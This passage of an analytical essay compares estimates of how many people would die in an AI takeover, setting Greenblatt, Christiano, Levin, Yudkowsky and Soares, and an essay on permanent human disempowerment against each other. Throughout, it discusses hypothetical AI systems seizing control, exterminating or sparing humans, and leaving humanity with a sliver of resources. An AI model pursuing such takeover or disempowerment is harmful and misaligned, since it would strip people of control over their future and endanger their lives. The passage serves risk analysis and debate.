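The 68 per cent estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that a small motive to spare people would exist. In later discussion, Greenblatt said he thought it more likely than not that AIs would be slightly kind, and also more likely than not that trade with distant parties would protect people. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance of being true, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one was. Someone who accepted the argument from kindness but rejected the one from trade would put the chance that a small motive existed and was enough at only 48 per cent. One commenter on the notes put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance of concern that came from training at only about 1 per cent. With the commenter's figure for any such motive, the chance that one would exist and be enough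 falls to about 10 per cent.

### Why other estimates differ

Christiano's and Greenblatt's figures measure different things. Christiano gives a takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, whereas Greenblatt expects half of all people to die on average. Christiano's figure also includes the risks from wars between AIs, hostile preferences, and AIs that care a little about humans but fail to coordinate. Someone could reject his whole argument about slight concern and still have to account for those risks.

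Levin, who commented on Greenblatt's notes, expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks partial disasters are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold losses down until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

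His overall forecast, which does not assume a takeover, gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He gives an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The figure of 89 per cent follows if only the first two groups count as takeovers and about half of people die in the second:

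(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, Levin assumes that almost no takeover is bloodless. If takeovers that killed hardly anyone made up ten of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70 per cent. The comparison with airliners supports his view that outcomes would be extreme, but not which extreme is more likely. Greenblatt points to human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. Levin's side can reply that the leaders of a coup usually want a population to rule, while an AI might not.

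Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they do not claim complete certainty. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save the friend. Their confidence depends on their belief that training will almost never produce the right kind of concern, and that distortion will spoil most of what it does produce. Soares was less definite in his exchange with Christiano, writing that he had not really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent.

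Soares and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as death. Soares expects that most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains in an alien zoo. Greenblatt agrees that this is death if the person would have objected, but he thinks it quite plausible that many people would stay alive in the ordinary sense, because building shelters for them would delay the AI only slightly more than scanning them would.

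*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes the most hopeful view of survival, arguing that humanity will probably live on with a sliver of the universe's resources and no control over the rest. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no motive to mistreat them as farmers mistreat chickens, and good living conditions would take only a small part of whatever resources it allotted to them. The argument depends on AIs having at least a slight regard for human welfare. The essay suggests that training on human writing might give them about as much regard for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would not want to see die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

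A reader objected that the balance was very fragile, since a little less concern for humans would lead to extinction and a little more would lead AIs to share power, but the range between those outcomes is wide. An AI that gave humans a billionth of its budget could keep them alive, and one that gave them a thousandth, a million times as much, would still control nearly everything. Another reader cited how humans have treated indigenous peoples and endangered species, but in those cases, as with the settlers in the Americas, sparing the weaker side often meant giving up a great deal.

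The essay is also more about the future of humanity than about the people alive today. In reply to a reader, its author accepted that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and restart the species later from genetic data and internet archives. The author counts that as preserving the future of humanity, but it would be extinction by Greenblatt's definition.
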